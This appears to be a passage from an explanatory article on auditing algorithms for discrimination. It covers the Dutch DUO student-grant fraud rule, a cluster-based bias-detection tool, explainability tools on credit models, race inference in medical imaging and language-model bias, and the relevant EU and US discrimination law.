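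People set the rule's weights by hand, so training couldn't introduce label bias. In the two-part formula, the gap comes entirely from direct use of shifted features. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit, traced the gap feature by feature for the 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. Of these students, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe.

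| Feature | Share of students with a non-European background | Who scored higher | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63% in the lowest vocational courses, 13% at university | Vocational students | Widens it |
| Distance | 42% within 1 km of parents, 11% beyond 50 km | Students living close by | Widens it |
| Age | 43% at ages 25–50, much lower among younger students | Younger students | Narrows it |

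The difference in age between the groups partly offset their other differences, but the rule still rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, twice the rate for students of Dutch origin.

In 2019, when most recipients were vocational students, a simple comparison would have missed the problem because of missing data. Algorithm Audit's counts imply that the rule rated 29% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 30% of everyone else. But many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO didn't know, and the rule gave anyone with an unknown distance a score of zero. Among students with a known distance, the rates were 48% for those with a non-European background and 34% for everyone else.

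After the algorithm ranked students by score, DUO staff went down the list and chose whom to investigate, following written instructions. In 2014 they were 6.2 times as likely to select a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Among students the algorithm had rated high risk, the ratio was still 5.5, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and mentions the instructions, which exempted student houses from home visits, as a possible cause.

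The recorded outcomes don't show whether the extra checks were justified. From the published figures, about 60% of the 2014 home visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. But DUO made these findings itself, sometimes on "extremely weak" evidence according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, and it lost a quarter of the court cases, so the gap isn't good evidence that DUO should have checked the first group even more. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data couldn't establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because the selection was biased and a separate random sample was too small.

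### Looking for groups without group labels

Most organisations can't ask a statistics office for their clients' backgrounds, and European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for groups with unusual outcomes without using any protected attribute. It adapts an existing method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering:

1. Start with everyone in one cluster, using 80% of the data.
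2. Pick the cluster in which the outcome (here, a high-risk rating) varies most.
3. Split it in two by putting together people whose features match in most categories.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough and at least one has an average outcome no lower than the original cluster's.
5. Repeat until no more splits are possible.
6. On the remaining 20% of the data, test whether each cluster's outcome differs from everyone else's.

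The second condition in step 4 has no effect. A cluster's average is a weighted average of its two halves' averages, so at least one half always has an average as high as the cluster's. The minimum cluster size therefore determines where the splitting stops.

A null simulation by Holstege and colleagues shows why step 6 uses held-out data. They simulated data for 1,000 people in five groups whose feature means differed but whose outcomes came from the same distribution, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they measured outcomes on the data used to form the clusters, they found substantial differences that didn't exist. On held-out data the differences vanished. Testing several clusters still produced too many false alarms until they applied a Bonferroni correction, which kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5% but also made the test miss more real differences.

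In another version, Holstege and colleagues trained a logistic regression on labels unrelated to the groups. The model's predictions still differed between clusters because it had fitted some noise in the features. A t-test often detected this difference, while a test that compared it with results from shuffled labels did not. They leave the choice of test to the user. The t-test is right for assessing how the model treats people, since applicants receive the prediction whether or not it came from noise.

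For the 214,599 students in 2014 with a known distance, the tool returned three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

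The ordering is right, but the evidence for the tool is weaker than it looks in the table. The tool builds its clusters from the rule's inputs, and the outcome is the rule's output. Any rule that uses education and distance will rate some combinations of them higher than others, so the tool would have found clusters even in a perfectly fair rule. With this many students, even the middle cluster's difference of 2 percentage points from everyone else was highly statistically significant.

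The link to migration background came from data outside the tool. Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, and Holstege and colleagues averaged these shares over each cluster. They had no individual records of background. Without the aggregate figures, an auditor would have learned only that the rule targeted vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from the score table.

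The three clusters also miss roughly half of the disparity. If background made no difference to the high-risk rate within a cluster, the figures in the table would produce rates of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the rest, a gap of 10 points. Algorithm Audit's counts for the same population give about 37% and 16%, a gap of 21 points. An earlier run by Algorithm Audit with a different minimum cluster size found high-risk rates of 3%, 21% and 53%, so the broad pattern is fairly stable, although the exact groups are not. The tool seems most useful as a guide to where to look when the model is too complicated to read, and Holstege and colleagues describe it as a starting point for human experts.

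### Commercial tools on credit data

DUO's rule had three inputs, but lenders' models can have hundreds. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested whether explanation tools could find the inputs responsible for disparities. They worked with the nonprofit FinRegLab and seven companies that sell such tools, and also used open-source tools. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, all trained on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

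Since nobody knew the true causes of the disparities, the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They gave the features that each tool had named the same distribution in every group and measured how far the disparity fell. They also changed the named features in a favourable direction and compared the effect with that of changing randomly chosen or closely correlated features. Some tools passed these tests comfortably, but others did no better than random choice, a serious failing in a product that a lender might use to demonstrate compliance.

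The better tools mostly produced similar results, particularly after the researchers grouped related features. A complex model may use mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, so two tools can identify the same problem through different inputs.

When the researchers followed companies' recommendations to drop the few features that contributed most to disparities, fairness did not improve significantly and predictions became significantly worse. Correlation between features plausibly explains this. Suppose 40 features each have a mean shift of 0.5 in the same direction and every pair has a within-group correlation of 0.5. The largest shift that any weighted sum of them can have is 0.70. Dropping four of them leaves it at 0.70, so a retrained model can recover nearly all the group information from the other 36.

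Methods that built fairness into training from the start did better and gave lenders a range of models with different balances between accuracy and disparity. But a model trained to equalise outcomes may favour people for an irrelevant trait, as the hair-length simulation showed. The study is also from 2023, and its models had gone through much less testing and revision than those lenders deploy. The data provider had masked some feature descriptions, so the companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending to judge a feature. The study is better evidence for testing a tool before relying on it than for any estimate of how well current tools work.

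### When the inputs have no names

An X-ray consists of pixels rather than named features such as education or distance. A pixel in a fixed position may show bone in one patient and lung in another, so the difference between two groups' average values for that pixel is weak evidence of what a model can learn from the whole image.

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found no simple explanation for why neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and breast density with 0.61, far below the networks' results on X-rays. The networks also still worked on images that the researchers had cropped, blurred or filtered. An auditor who compared the mean of every plausible proxy across groups would have wrongly concluded that the images contained little information about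 race.

That is evidence of proxy capacity. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to showing proxy use by examining networks trained to detect disease. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps. Correcting the gaps worked on data from the original source but often failed on data from elsewhere. On that outside data, the networks that encoded the least demographic information tended to be the fairest. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't prove that the encoded information caused the gaps.

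Here, shifts in means are useful for describing the network's internal values rather than its raw inputs. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the values from earlier layers, so the weight-times-shift identity holds exactly for those values and the score they produce, before any conversion to a probability. An auditor can measure the shift of each internal value and multiply it by its weight to find its contribution. But the auditor loses the interpretation, because an internal value with a large contribution isn't a named feature, such as income, that a lender could defend or remove.

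Language models raise the same difficulty with text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, without stating anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those speakers, compared with 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. The models tested were older ones, up to GPT-4, but the method is still useful. Swapping names on an application would not have detected the effect, because the information was in the grammar and spelling.

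More recent hiring studies differ in which groups they find disadvantaged. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, randomised the names and qualifications on about 361,000 fictitious CVs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than comparable White men. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, all favouring Black and female candidates. The gaps appeared when they added realistic details such as a company description, even when the prompt included anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests. Models also inferred race from college affiliations. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore poor evidence about bias in a deployed system, including its direction.

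Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding and neutralising directions in the models' internal activations that tracked race and gender. Their method is similar to LEACE, and both can leave information about race and gender outside the directions they neutralise. Removing obvious cues from the text also leaves much of this information in place, as happened with the redacted admissions files.

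### What a flag means in law

A statistical flag alone doesn't establish unlawful discrimination. Under EU law, a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers differently. The EU's Court of Justice found the rule indirectly discriminatory because more than 80% of part-time workers were women.

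DUO's aim of preventing misuse was legitimate, and distance from parents did have a consistent statistical relationship with misuse, but its means of doing so were not justified. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria, and DataGuidance adds that they were based on "experience and common sense". A state commission on discrimination later criticised DUO for not sufficiently investigating alternatives to the algorithm. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission wants the government to check people at random or check everyone. Random checks would also produce the unbiased outcome data that the DUO audit lacked.

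The government has accepted liability and set aside 80 million euros. Cursor reports that students whom DUO fined or ordered to repay grants can receive 2,000 euros each, including those who really were living at home, because the discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful.

American lending law has two doctrines, and a flagged feature means something different under each. One of them, disparate impact, concerns the effect of a practice. As Blattner and Spiess describe it, a plaintiff must first show that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative with less adverse impact would reasonably meet that need. A test of proxy capacity doesn't complete the first step, because it doesn't measure harm. A gap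 decomposition is more relevant. The poor results from dropping features suggest that a search for alternatives has to consider whole models.

In April 2025, an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the disparate-impact doctrine from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender's obligations depend on which version of the regulation is in force. An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. When Blattner and Spiess wrote, the Court had not ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows them.

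Disparate treatment concerns decisions based on the protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Sharma treats features that strongly reveal the attribute as a risk under this doctrine and notes that lenders typically remove them. The US Federal Reserve defines a proxy more narrowly, as a feature that predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Length of credit history could reveal age but would not meet this definition if it also predicted repayment for other reasons. Sharma finds the definition impractical for screening features. By contrast, a reviewer who looked only for stand-ins would approve the employer's test score despite its effect on hiring rates.
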